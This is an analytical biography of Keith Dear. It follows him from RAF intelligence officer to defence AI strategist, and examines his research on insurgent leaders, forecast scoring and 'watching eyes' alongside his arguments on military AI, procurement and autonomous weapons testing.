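# Keith Dear: from Royal Air Force intelligence officer to defence AI strategist

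## Air force intelligence work and academic training

Keith Dear is a former Royal Air Force (RAF) intelligence officer who founded and now runs Cassi, an AI strategy start-up. Between those roles, he advised the UK Prime Minister on defence and technology and led a technology centre at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. Most of the facts about his career come from profiles that he or his employers supplied, which give more detail about places than dates.

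Dear spent 18 years as a Royal Air Force intelligence officer, collecting and assessing information about adversaries to help commanders make decisions, according to his speaker biography for an MIT Technology Review event. *Dr Keith Dear*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, lists service in Iraq and three deployments to Afghanistan. He also went to Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, with the United Nations, and to Mali alongside French forces. He was the US Air Force's specialist on the Russian Air Force during an exchange posting in Las Vegas.

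The profiles do not give dates for these postings, the units he served with as a regular, or the years he joined and left. By 2016 he was a wing commander, the RAF equivalent of a lieutenant colonel, according to the author note in Hetherington and Dear's article *Assessing Assessments* in the RAF journal *Air Power Review*. The note lists experience in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, "analysing human behaviours and systems". He has since risen one rank, to group captain, in the reserves.

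Dear earned a BA in history, politics and international relations from Lancaster University in 2002, an MA with distinction from King's College London in 2011, a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in experimental psychology in 2018, and an Executive MBA from Cambridge in 2023. Profiles of him disagree on the subject of the MA. RUSI lists it as War Studies, and MIT Technology Review lists it as Terrorism and Counter-Terrorism. He won the O'Dwyer-Russell Prize for the highest MA grade. In 2016, while working on his doctorate, he received the Chief of the Air Staff's Fellows Award. According to *Keith Dear*, a profile by Clare Hall, the Cambridge college where he is a fellow, the award goes to the RAF officer who has contributed most to thinking about air power.

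In his three main early papers, all of which have questions for titles, Dear asked whether practices that security organisations already used were working. These practices were killing insurgent leaders, briefing commanders on what the enemy would do next, and putting up posters of staring eyes to deter thieves.

### Killing insurgent leaders

Dear developed his MA work into *Beheading the hydra? Does killing terrorist or insurgent leaders work?* (2013), a 45-page peer-reviewed article in the journal *Defence Studies*. The title refers to the Greek myth in which the hydra grew new heads when Heracles cut one off, an image of the usual objection to killing leaders, that a group will replace the leader it loses. RUSI describes the article as the most viewed in the journal's history.

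Scholars have reached opposite conclusions about whether killing or capturing insurgent leaders works, partly because they mean different things by "work". The Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, uses four tests: whether the insurgency ends sooner, whether the government side comes out ahead, whether the violence becomes less intense and whether the insurgents mount fewer attacks. The brief finds that killing or capturing leaders helps on all four, and it finds little sign that dead leaders become useful martyrs.

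Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, instead studied whether groups resume their attacks after losing a leader. Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as other groups to do so within a year, according to a review of her book from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University. She concluded that the tactic sometimes works but will probably do little against organisations such as ISIS, al Qaeda and Hamas. These results are compatible, because a tactic may shorten the average insurgency and still fail against the few groups that governments most want to destroy. Governments also do not pick their targets at random, so groups that lose their leaders may differ from those that do not in ways that also affect how much they fight afterwards.

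A third possibility is that the strikes increase terrorism. *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, Martin's account of research by Anouk Rigterink, notes that the United States had carried out more than 6,700 drone strikes by January 2020. Killing a terrorist group's leader should reduce later attacks if the group is cohesive. Rigterink's research examines how much control leaders have over their fighters, and suggests that a strike may weaken that control and lead to more attacks.

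### Scoring intelligence predictions

Dear wrote *Assessing Assessments* with John Hetherington, a warrant officer in the British Army's Intelligence Corps. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and concerns intelligence work that both men had done on operations. They use "assessment" for the summary of past and present events that a commander receives, and "prediction", or predictive intelligence, for the part of it that estimates what an enemy or third party will do next.

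Hetherington and Dear complain that nobody in the British military counted how often intelligence analysts' predictions came true. Without a count, analysts get no feedback, and training rewards qualities other than accuracy. They quote Sean Ryan, a former British military intelligence officer, who wrote that exercises mark students mainly on delivery and plausibility, and that many exercises have no right answer written into them. A bad prediction also does harm after the briefing, because staff who have publicly accepted it tend to let it shape how they read later reports. In a footnote, Hetherington and Dear cite a case from the military scholar Jim Storr of an intelligence cell that made up an attack, and add that they had witnessed similar things several times.

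Hetherington and Dear looked to North America for evidence that analysts could do better. In a forecasting project that the US intelligence community funded, outsiders with no access to secret material were 30% more accurate than professional analysts who had it. The organisers then put the best outsiders, whom they called superforecasters, into teams, and by Hetherington and Dear's account the gap widened to 60% and then 78% in later rounds. The 30% figure comes from a *Washington Post* column, and the percentages do not show how accurate either group was. Hetherington and Dear note that the underlying accuracy appeared to be unpublished. However, David Mandel, a defence researcher, found that Canadian intelligence analysts predicted very accurately, perhaps because they looked 6 to 12 months ahead instead of 12 to 36, and because they were not anonymous.

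The proposed remedy starts with how analysts word probabilities. British doctrine already had an "uncertainty yardstick" that ties phrases to numbers, though only the higher headquarters used it routinely. On this yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a chance below 10%, "likely" means 55–70%, "highly likely" means 75–85%, and "almost certain" means above 90%. Two more phrases cover other chances between 10% and 90%.

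Hetherington and Dear wanted every level to use the yardstick. They also argued that a prediction needs a deadline, using the example of the public terrorism threat level from MI5, the UK's domestic security service. The level was then "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely. On the yardstick that is a 75–85% chance, but no period was given. If the period is a day, Britain had faced at least a three-in-four chance of an attack every day since 2014, which they call "plainly absurd". If there is no period, nobody can ever show the prediction to be wrong.

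Predictions with numbers and deadlines can be recorded and checked against events. One prediction proves almost nothing. If an analyst gives an event a 35% chance and it happens, the analyst may have judged badly, or the estimate may have been sound, since about one in three such events should happen. A few hundred predictions give much better evidence. Events that an analyst rates at 90% should happen about nine times in ten, and if those rated at 70% happen only a third of the time, the analyst or the method has a problem. The paper concludes that a commander gains more from knowing how good the intelligence staff is in general than from knowing the probability it has put on a particular event.

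This test, which forecasters call calibration, is necessary but not enough. An analyst who predicted every day that the chance of an attack equalled its long-run average would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone plan the next day's patrol. A full score must also reward forecasts that distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones. The article gives no formula of its own for this and refers readers to *Superforecasting*, a book on the American project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders.

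The hardest objection Hetherington and Dear address is that a good prediction can lead to action that stops it from coming true. If an analyst warns of an ambush and the commander reroutes the convoy, no ambush takes place and the prediction is recorded as wrong. Hetherington and Dear reply that reviewers should also log whether anyone acted on the prediction, and they suggest that the share of predictions that prompt action might be a key measure of usefulness. This only partly answers the objection, because a false alarm can also cause a commander to reroute a convoy. The measure would therefore reward alarming predictions along with accurate ones unless, as Hetherington and Dear hope, the action uncovers evidence of what the enemy had planned.

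They also accepted that the audit might go badly. Combat involves so many interacting parts, and such poor information, that much of it may be unpredictable. If so, analysts would do better to focus on getting accurate, current information to commanders quickly. They wanted an outside body to run the review, either another staff, a company or a university partner. It could begin with the electronic records of the campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. If some British analysts proved reliably better than the rest, the military should group them into what the article calls a "special forces" of forecasters.

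### Watching eyes

At Oxford, Dear moved from predicting behaviour to influencing it. His 2018 thesis, which King's College London lists as *Towards a psychology of surveillance: do 'watching eyes' affect behaviour?*, examines the claim that a picture of eyes makes people behave as though they are being watched. The RAF and the US Air Force funded the research. British authorities were already acting on the claim. West Midlands Police had put pictures of eyes on 100 buses in 2006 to discourage theft, and the government's 2017 litter strategy recommended eye posters.

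Early experiments had found that pictures of eyes made people more generous, but in 2017 a larger review of 27 experiments found no effect on the proportion of people who gave. Dear proposed an explanation with Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox, also of Oxford's psychology department. If the pictures work by making people worry about their reputation, generosity is a poor test of the effect, because giving a lot does not reliably improve a person's reputation and giving lavishly can even harm it. Being caught littering or cheating almost always harms it. Pictures of eyes should therefore deter bad behaviour more reliably than they encourage good behaviour.

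Dear, Dutton and Fox tested this in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), a meta-analysis pooling the results of earlier experiments. They reviewed 113 articles on eye images, found 19 on antisocial behaviour and dropped six because the design did not fit or they could not get usable data. The remaining 13 articles contained 15 experiments. Most measured littering or dishonesty, and the others covered bribery in economic games, engine idling, bicycle theft and dog fouling.

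They measured the effect as an odds ratio. Suppose that *a* people misbehave and *b* do not when eyes are on display, and that *c* misbehave and *d* do not when there are no eyes. The odds ratio is (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*), and a value below 1 means less misbehaviour with the eyes on display. The team pooled the ratios using two models. The fixed-effects model assumes that every experiment measures the same true effect, and gives the most precise experiments the most weight. The random-effects model lets the true effect differ between settings and spreads the weight more evenly.

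| Experiments pooled | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| 12, without three whose signs also carried written warnings | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| All 15 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

*Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* reports in its abstract a 35% reduction in the risk of antisocial behaviour, based on 15 experiments with 2,035 participants. The paper's table of results adds up to more than 3,500 people; 2,035 is close to the number who saw the eyes. An earlier version of the result, in Fox's *Does Technological Surveillance Change Behavior?* (2018), a report to the US Air Force, gave a 32% reduction from 14 experiments.

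The odd figure in the table is the fixed-effects odds ratio of 0.88, a reduction of only 12% in the odds. It is so close to 1 largely because of a single trial, which was big enough to take about half the weight in that model. In that trial, the charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters with eyes on them to discourage dog fouling, and found slightly more fouling where the posters were, relative to the comparison areas. Since the results varied far more than chance would explain, the random-effects figure is the better summary. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.47 to 0.90, so the true average reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about a tenth to about a half.

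The 35% fall is also in the odds of misbehaviour (an odds ratio of 0.65), so "risk" is the wrong word. When misbehaviour is common, the risk falls by much less than the odds. In the largest of the littering experiments, 54% of people littered without the eyes and 47% with them, so the odds fell by about 24% but the share of people who littered fell by only 13%. The abstract's comparison with security cameras, which it credits with cutting crime by 16%, is too favourable to the posters for another reason. Only one of the 15 experiments, on bicycle theft, measured the sort of crime that cameras are meant to prevent. Its signs also bore a police logo and a written warning to thieves, so the eyes may not explain its result.

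Dear and colleagues found no statistical sign that unpublished failures had skewed the literature. They did list other weaknesses, including the mixture of experimental designs and the tendency of early studies in a field to exaggerate effects, and wrote that it would be "premature to place too much weight on our findings". Yet in the abstract they judged the evidence sufficient to justify using the posters. The case for the posters rests mainly on their price, since they cost almost nothing and so are worth trying even if the chance of success is modest.

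Later experiments have mostly tested generosity, so they tell us more about the theory than about the 35% figure. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021) reports an attempt to repeat the classic finding with 355 participants in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. The eyes made no difference to what people gave. This fits Dear's prediction that generosity would respond poorly, for which the study cites his meta-analysis. But participants who decided in public also gave no more, although they reported feeling more observed, which is a problem for any theory that feeling watched changes behaviour. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) found an effect on gifts to charity but none on gifts to strangers, which again suggests that any effect of eyes depends heavily on the setting. Neither experiment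 measured littering, lying or theft.

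## Writing on military AI and advising the Prime Minister

In October 2018, while still a serving wing commander and doctoral student, Dear argued that machines should take over most of his own profession's work. He wrote several more articles on military AI over the next year, then joined the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street as an adviser on defence and technology. By May 2021 he had left for a job in business.

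### Automating intelligence work

In *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Dear called on the Ministry of Defence to automate 60% of its intelligence collection, processing and analysis by 2025. Analysts already had far more material than they could read or watch. In 2011, the US Air Force recorded about 37 years' worth of video. Analysts also struggled to make connections between the reports they did read. In Basra in 2005, Dear took weeks to realise that two insurgents with the same name, in different parts of the city, were not the same person. He thought AI could quickly have told them apart and written a biography of each.

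Dear also saw automation as a way for countries with high wages to make up for having fewer personnel. In 2016 Britain spent about $52 billion on defence and had 152,000 active personnel, while Russia spent $58.9 billion and had more than 831,000. He feared that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up.

Dear justified the 60% target with estimates from the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology, with some adaptation, could automate 64% of data collection and 69% of data processing. Those estimates were not specific to intelligence work and left out analysis, which is harder to automate. Near the end of the article, Dear narrowed the target to 60% of collection, processing and "current intelligence updates", which fits the estimates better. He did not specify whether he meant 60% of tasks, working hours or posts, so nobody could have checked in 2025 whether the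 ministry had met the target. He and Hetherington had criticised the terrorism threat level for being just as hard to check. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), Dear told MPs there was still "a huge say-do gap" between how UK defence talks about AI and what it uses.

Dear expected colleagues to object, and borrowed his replies from *The Future of the Professions*, a book by Richard and Daniel Susskind. The Susskinds observed that professionals expect AI to transform every profession except their own, cite their hardest cases as a reason not to automate the easy ones, and judge future technology by the faults of today's. Dear admitted that the last habit was understandable in a ministry whose staff often could not log on to its intranet. These replies explain why analysts might resist automation, but they do not show that the analysts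 would be wrong. Much of Dear's evidence came from areas such as medical diagnosis and company earnings reports, where the data do not come from an enemy trying to deceive the reader.

His case was stronger for routine imagery analysis, such as counting the holes in a bombed runway. He wanted software to do this work while people corrected its mistakes, until it outperformed them. Fewer experts would then supervise it, working with coders and statisticians. Dear did not assume that people and machines would always do best together. In chess, human–machine teams beat computers for years, but by 2018 he thought the human partner was starting to make the team worse. He suggested that senior commanders, too, might end up stepping in only when something went wrong.

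### Judgement, data and command

Dear turned from analysts to commanders in *More Science, Less Art* (2019), an article for the RAF's *Air and Space Power Review*. He was then working on innovation at Joint Forces Command, the headquarters for capabilities shared by the three services. He complained that some senior officers justified their decisions by "military judgement" or gut feeling. In a strict hierarchy, it is hard to question a plan based on the commander's intuition without seeming to question the commander. If commanders instead state their assumptions and predict what an operation will achieve, their staff can challenge the reasoning and compare the prediction with the result.

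Dear used Afghanistan to show what better data could add. In 2008 the intelligence staff of the NATO-led force relied heavily on an opinion survey that grouped Afghans into a few large regions. He thought such figures meaningless in a war driven by local feuds, and contrasted them with research from *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018), by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. One study of 250 villages found that aid projects reduced violence only after 12 months, and only where violence had been moderate. Another found that aid may have brought stability to Taliban-controlled areas but seemed to increase violence in government-controlled ones. A commander with only regional averages might therefore pay for projects that made some districts more dangerous.

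The main objection to planning wars this way is that the United States had already tried it, with poor results. In "effects-based operations", planners estimated the first-, second- and third-order consequences of an attack before deciding what to hit. They came to treat distant consequences as if they were as predictable as the path of a guided bomb. Dear accepted that this had contributed to the chaos in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, banned the term and insisted that officers accept the uncertainty of war.

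Dear replied that Mattis's correction had been necessary, but that effects-based planning had at least made officers explain what they expected an attack to achieve. After the military abandoned it, he wrote, some senior officers no longer felt any need to predict the outcome. He proposed a "third way" between mathematical certainty and gut feeling, in which planners give probabilities, show their reasoning and correct it when they are wrong.

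This is a good answer to the charge of overconfidence, since a planner who gives an attack a 40% chance of success is not claiming to know what will happen. It is less convincing about learning from mistakes, which by his and Hetherington's own reasoning takes a few hundred predictions. Commanders make far fewer big decisions than that, and rarely face the same circumstances twice.

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that command depends on abduction (inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence), while machine learning depends on induction (generalising from past cases), and that more data or computing power would not turn induction into abduction. In 2019, Dear had rejected a similar idea from T. E. Lawrence (Lawrence of Arabia), who wrote that books can teach nine-tenths of tactics but that the remaining tenth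 is irrational. Dear thought that even this tenth had a logic, such as working out what the enemy expects and doing something else, and that a commander could explain it. The 2023 argument is also weaker than it was, because it concerns "narrow" AI, and general-purpose language models can now suggest explanations and compare them. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with defence practitioners and lawyers, lists legal accountability among the practical obstacles that remain.

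In November 2019 Dear and Ali Hossaini introduced a special issue of the *RUSI Journal* on AI, which they had edited as guests, with *The AI Special Issue*. Dear's own contribution on command, *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, predicts four changes:

- Predictive software will let governments and armed forces intervene much earlier, which he calls "cognitive manoeuvre".
- People will take themselves out of decisions as machines outperform them in more and more areas.
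- Machines will give advice that is correct but difficult to explain.
- In the short term, decision-makers will have to spell out their assumptions so that others can compare them with the machine's analysis.

Dear wrote in *More Science, Less Art* that people must make the logic of a task explicit before they can automate it. This is true of a program that follows rules written by a person, but a machine-learning system finds its own patterns in examples, and its designers may not know why it gave a particular answer. AI could therefore make commanders explain their own reasoning more clearly and still give them advice they have to take on trust, which fits badly with Dear's demand for open reasoning.

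Dear raised this problem in May 2020, when he spoke in a personal capacity to Dom Nicholls of the *Daily Telegraph* for *Artificial intelligence ‘could be worth a thousand Napoleons’ to the military*. He compared military AI to the Prussian staff system of the early nineteenth century. After repeated defeats, he said, the Prussians stopped waiting for another Frederick the Great and built headquarters full of narrow specialists, hoping to produce "a thousand Napoleons". But AI might also recommend things no general would think of. In 2016 DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat the world's best player of the board game Go with moves nobody had seen before. Dear asked, but did not answer, whether commanders should risk lives on an equally strange recommendation from a system that had usually been right in wargames.

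He was less optimistic in this interview than in his 2018 article. He said AI might make the world more stable by giving governments a more accurate picture of events, but it could also find and exploit weaknesses in how individual commanders think. He compared the position of psychologists and AI researchers to that of the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons.

### Russia's prospects in AI

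Dear's 2019 article *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?* appeared in the same volume of the *RUSI Journal*. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Dear compared this ambition with the state of Russia's start-ups, supercomputers, electronics industry, education system, industrial base and business climate. He concluded that Russia's foundations for successful AI research were weak and getting weaker. He judged the commercial software sector too small to support the Kremlin's plans and did not expect state-controlled research to make up the difference.

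CSET's *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, a Georgetown University study that cites Dear's article, also shows how much Russian AI research depended on the state. Most of the institutions that led Russia's English-language publications on AI received several kinds of public funding. Dear's forecast has held up well so far. OODA Loop's *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* contrasts Russia's absence, three years into the boom, with the billions of dollars that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending. However, Dear's measures mainly show whether a country can develop leading AI, and a country that cannot may still fight effectively with AI it buys or copies.

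### The post at No 10

According to RUSI, Dear was an expert adviser in Boris Johnson's No 10 on defence modernisation and the Integrated Review, the government's review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. RUSI says he also led on space strategy there and advised on national strategies for emerging technology. King's College London describes his role slightly differently, as covering science, technology, space and modernising defence.

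Neither profile includes his start or end date. According to a speaker profile from DSEI, a London arms fair, he worked on the Integrated Review in 2020. In the author note to his 14 May 2021 article for Wavell Room, a website about British defence, he is described as a former adviser who was now "leading emerging technology development in business".

The Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* does not list "expert adviser" among the main kinds of adviser. It describes special advisers as temporary civil servants who may give party-political advice. Policy advisers are experts whom ministers choose personally, but they follow the normal civil service rules and stay out of party politics. Dear's title and the subjects he advised on suggest something close to a policy adviser, a role the institute calls "ill-defined", but his profiles do not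 give the terms of his employment. No 10 still uses the title for people from very different backgrounds. Dunton (2026) reported in *No.10 appoints ‘expert adviser on structure and process’* that Andy Burnham gave it to a former BBC executive soon after becoming Prime Minister.

### The Integrated Review

The government announced the review in December 2019, scaled back the work in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and confirmed in July that it had restarted. It published the result in March 2021.

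Accounts of Dear's part in it differ. The DSEI profile describes him as "leading in the re-write" in 2020. Air Marshal Edward Stringer, a retired RAF officer who gave evidence beside Dear in February 2026, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Dear was part of the "writing team". Stringer's description is more modest and comes from someone other than Dear, although he mentioned it only in passing. Both accounts could be true if Dear led on some parts of the text.

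Other people certainly shaped the review. RUSI's *The UK in a Changing World*, a podcast episode about Britain's recent strategic reviews, introduces John Bew, a former foreign policy adviser to the Prime Minister, as "the penholder", or main drafter. Professor Sir Anthony Finkelstein told a UK parliamentary committee that some of the review's terminology came from a paper he had helped write. None of these accounts credits Dear with a particular passage.

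At the time, MPs could not tell who was in charge of the review either. In its August 2020 report, *In Search of Strategy*, the House of Commons Defence Committee asked which minister would chair the review in the Prime Minister's absence, and what role the No 10 Policy Unit and specialist advisers would play. Tom McKane, a former head of strategy at the Ministry of Defence, had warned the committee that the Prime Minister would not have time to oversee the work every day. According to PoliticsHome's *Number 10 urged to reveal who is driving major defence review*, the committee's chair, Tobias Ellwood, complained that the "key players" were still unknown and said such an important review should not happen "behind closed doors".

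Much of the speculation was about Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, and The Independent reported repeated claims that he might have an influential role. Dear had discussed Cummings in *More Science, Less Art*, citing a talk about how physicists and mathematicians had modelled voters' behaviour for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum. He dismissed some of the talk as hyperbole, but concluded from it that the RAF needed more specialists in statistics.

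Conrad Prince, a former deputy director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, noted in *Britain's Integrated Review* how much of the published review dealt with technological subjects such as cyber and space. The review aimed to make Britain a "science and tech superpower" and its armed forces the most innovative and effective in the world for their size. Johnson promised to make the country "a meaningful actor in space", with one strategy for military and civil space policy. The UK government's *Defence Space Strategy* later quoted this passage.

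These aims depended on money and on events outside defence. In the defence plan that followed the review, the UK government cited £188 billion of spending over four years, an increase of £24 billion, and admitted that earlier reviews had been "over-ambitious and under-funded". In King's College London's *The Integrated Review*, Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, warned that the government could not achieve many of the international goals unless its domestic technology policy succeeded.

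### Two rules for buying equipment

Dear gave his own view two months after publication, in Wavell Room's *Innovation and the Integrated Review* (2021). He supported the aim of having the most innovative armed forces for their size, but thought the Ministry of Defence would fail to achieve it without changing how it bought equipment. Ellwood had pointed out that some army vehicles dated from the early 1960s. Dear proposed two rules to prevent this.

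Under the first, no equipment could take more than five years from contract to delivery. Dear called it the "Roper rule", after William Roper, who had recently run procurement for the US Air Force. He argued that programmes lasting 15 to 20 years outlast the threats, technology and government priorities they began with. His example was Roper's new fighter programme, which had used digital design to fly an aircraft within 12 months and which Dear wrote was on course to deliver within five years.

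That example now looks weaker, because the US Air Force did not choose Boeing to build the production fighter until March 2025. It also shows that the rule, which limits only the time from contract to delivery, ignores any years spent on design and indecision before the main contract. Dear made no exceptions, even for nuclear submarines, which take longer than five years to build.

The second rule would make the ministry dispose of at least 6% of its assets every year and put the money into new capabilities. Dear calculated that this would move about 30% of the defence budget over five years and replace all equipment every 17 years. The 17-year figure is 100 divided by 6, and holds only if the oldest equipment always goes first. The 30% figure is harder to follow, because 6% of the ministry's equipment is not worth 6% of its annual spending, much of which pays for people, as Dear had stressed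 in 2018.

He wanted the percentage to be arbitrary so that the army, navy and air force could not argue their way out of it. As evidence, he cited a McKinsey study of 1,600 companies over 15 years, which found that those that moved money boldly into new areas earned 30% higher returns on average. But while a company can leave a market as it develops a new product, a government that scraps ships or aircraft before their replacements are ready has to do without them, whatever its enemies are doing.

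## Leading technology work at Fujitsu and testifying on autonomous weapons

Dear joined Fujitsu in January 2021, according to his Fujitsu profile, two months before the government published the Integrated Review. By April 2022 he was director of AI innovation at Fujitsu Defence and Security and a Global Fujitsu Distinguished Engineer. In June 2022 the company announced that he would lead its new Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies, and he was still its managing director in July 2024. King's College London says he spent three years at Fujitsu, but these dates indicate at least three and a half. He remained a senior adviser to the company after founding Cassi.

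### The £22 million centre

Fujitsu (2022) committed an initial £22 million to the centre, which would bring together its work on AI, quantum computing and digital twins. The centre would start in the company's Manchester offices, import technology from Japan and turn research into products. Fujitsu promised more than 200 skilled jobs within a year and a permanent campus, with the site to be announced that autumn. Neither of Dear's later profiles reports whether Fujitsu created the jobs or opened the campus. They list the centre's fields of work, such as computer vision and "collective intelligence", but not its sales or finished products.

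His best-documented project, which began before the centre opened, was Fujitsu's work on the UK's National Digital Twin programme. A digital twin is a computer model of a real object or system, kept up to date with data from it and used to test decisions. If a water company and an electricity company each build one, the two models cannot easily exchange data unless they follow the same standards, which the programme set out to write. Dear had come across the programme at No 10, and in Fujitsu's *How a sustainable and resilient society built with revolutionary digital twin technology* (2022) he described the company as its lead technical partner, working with the business department.

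Dear told the interviewer that Fujitsu had helped the department identify the programme's "pain points" and suggested ways round them. He also thought the work had helped Fujitsu find uses outside Japan for its own digital twin project. His main example was using a supercomputer to trace the knock-on effects of a flood. He presented this as something Fujitsu might offer and did not claim that the company had built it. He also said that bigger models contain more error, which he saw as a basic difficulty. This complicates his larger vision of "faster-than-real-time simulations of everything", because joining many twins together also combines their errors.

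Dear hoped to demonstrate Society 5.0, Japan's plan for merging the physical and digital worlds, at the 2025 Expo in Osaka. In 2023 he wrote two proposals for the British and Japanese governments, one for an "Anglo-Japanese Pacific Charter" and one for collaboration on technology. King's College London says this work took place "at the highest levels of government" but does not credit him with any agreement that followed.

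In the *RUSI Journal* article *Beyond the 'Geo' in Geopolitics*, Dear (2022) argued that technology was loosening the link between a country's power and its land and population. He claimed that automation lets a state create wealth and enlarge its armed forces with fewer people, and that states increasingly compete in a digital "metaverse" as well as on the ground. The first claim extends his 2018 case for automating intelligence work in a country with far fewer troops than Russia. The second is harder to accept as a break with geography, because digital power depends on chip factories, power stations and undersea cables, all of which an enemy can attack or cut off. Two years later, Dear wrote that every military revolution had come from planning for a particular war "in a specific geography".

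### The error-rate test

On 20 April 2023 Dear gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, stressing that he spoke in a personal capacity (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The other witnesses were Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London; Courtney Bowman, who directed privacy and civil liberties engineering at the software company Palantir; and James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe.

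Lord Clement-Jones asked whether any risk of malfunction in an autonomous weapon was acceptable. Dear said the answer was "always yes", as it already is with soldiers, and proposed a way to decide how much:

1. Put people through a task in a simulator, including under pressure, and count their mistakes. A false positive is an attack on something that is not a lawful target. A false negative is a failure to recognise a real one.
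2. Put the machine through the same task and count its mistakes.
3. If the machine makes fewer of both, let it do the task.

Dear thought it would be unethical for commanders not to delegate in such a case. He predicted that a bereaved parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for leaving a decision to a person when a machine would have been safer.

The test is conclusive only when both error rates fall. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass a checkpoint, 100 of them enemy and 900 civilian.

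| | Enemy vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 20 | 45 |
| Machine A | 10 | 18 |
| Machine B | 5 | 72 |

Machine A satisfies Dear's rule, but the rule does not cover machine B, which misses 15 fewer enemy vehicles than the crew and attacks 27 more civilian ones. Somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed enemy. If a wrongful attack is *w* times as bad, machine B does less harm than the crew only when 27*w* is less than 15, or *w* is below about 0.56. Hardly anyone would accept that attacking a civilian vehicle is only about half as bad as missing an enemy one.

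The answer also depends on the traffic. On a road with 100 enemy and 100 civilian vehicles, the same error rates would lead the crew to attack 5 civilian vehicles and machine B to attack 8. Machine B then does less harm whenever *w* is below 5, which more people might accept. So the same machine can be the better choice on one road and the worse choice on another.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by raising the level of confidence the machine needs before it fires, which reduces wrongful attacks but lets more enemies through. If they adjusted machine B until it attacked no more civilians than the crew did, and it still missed fewer enemies, the case for delegating would be strong again. But error rates measured in a simulator hold only while the real task resembles the simulated one, and an enemy will try to make the two differ. Dear gave the example of an adversary that starts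 putting anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs. He said operators would have to train machines to cope with such deception, as they already train people.

### Whether existing law is enough

Dear told the committee that autonomous weapons needed no new legal framework. International humanitarian law already requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and he thought testers could check whether a machine met those requirements. In his view, accountability would work as it does when a soldier goes wrong and the army asks whether it chose and trained the right person. For a machine, the army would ask whether the commander had checked the training data and understood the machine's limits.

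Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, objected that a commander can delegate judgement to a person but not to a machine. Dear replied that even with people, commanders rely mainly on training, limits and checks rather than trust. He accepted that machines raise some new questions, such as whether anyone has tested the data for bias or the system for resistance to tampering. Black broadly agreed that the necessary legal and approval processes already existed.

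Payne did not think that measuring machines against humanitarian law would settle the matter, because the law combines two ideas that can conflict: that everyone has a right to life, and that commanders must sometimes weigh numbers of deaths against each other. "How do you code those tensions to a machine?" he asked. In the checkpoint example, this is the problem of choosing *w*, which the law does not specify. Human commanders face the same conflict but can wait until a case arises to resolve it, whereas a programmer has to resolve at least part of it in advance.

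He also pointed out that some machines will do things no person can. Nobody can measure a human error rate for controlling a swarm of 10,000 drones. A commander could compare the swarm with the artillery barrage it would replace, but comparing two whole operations in a simulator is much harder. Dear's test therefore suits jobs that people already do, such as identifying vehicles, better than it suits the new kinds of weapon that worry his critics most.

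Bowman objected to judging by results at all. He said that in the just war tradition it matters that someone has worked through whether a target is lawful and the harm proportionate, and that error rates don't measure this. He thought such value judgements belonged to "moral human agents" and wanted designers to work out when a person should step in. Palantir argued in its written evidence that autonomous weapons deserve "special and separate consideration" because they call into question the human role in choosing targets. Dear would presumably reply by pointing to the bereaved parent, who would take no comfort from a careful human process that kills more people. Dear and Bowman disagreed about what makes a killing justifiable, which no weapons trial could settle.

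### Speed, escalation and the pause letter

An average error rate also does not show how mistakes cluster. One soldier's misjudgement usually affects one engagement, but a software fault is present in every copy and may affect all of them at once. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, had opened the session by asking whether such weapons would make conflicts escalate faster, and Dear answered with a comparison to finance.

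Dear said automated trades take place in about 0.004 seconds, too fast for a person to intervene, so exchanges use automatic "speed bumps" to catch errors. He expected machines to guard against other machines in war too, and pointed to research by the AI company Anthropic on using one AI system to train another to behave as people want. He thought that with such safeguards, the number of military "flash crashes" (sudden collapses like those that automated trading can cause) would stay "broadly flat".

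He then acknowledged the comparison's weak point, which is that no regulator can impose speed bumps on both sides in a war. Trading firms accept them only because a regulator can impose them on everyone, since a delay of one millisecond can reportedly cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In a war, each side will be tempted to remove its own. Payne described a RAND wargame in which the two sides, each unsure how much the other had automated, struck early and escalated quickly. These points make Dear's "broadly flat" look optimistic.

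He was dismissive of concerns about terrorists using autonomous weapons. He called *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about swarms of tiny killer drones, "propagandistic and overblown", since defenders could use jamming, camouflage or even nets. Jamming has since become a less reliable defence. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reports that some Ukrainian drones now use AI to find and attack targets when jamming has cut the link to their pilots.

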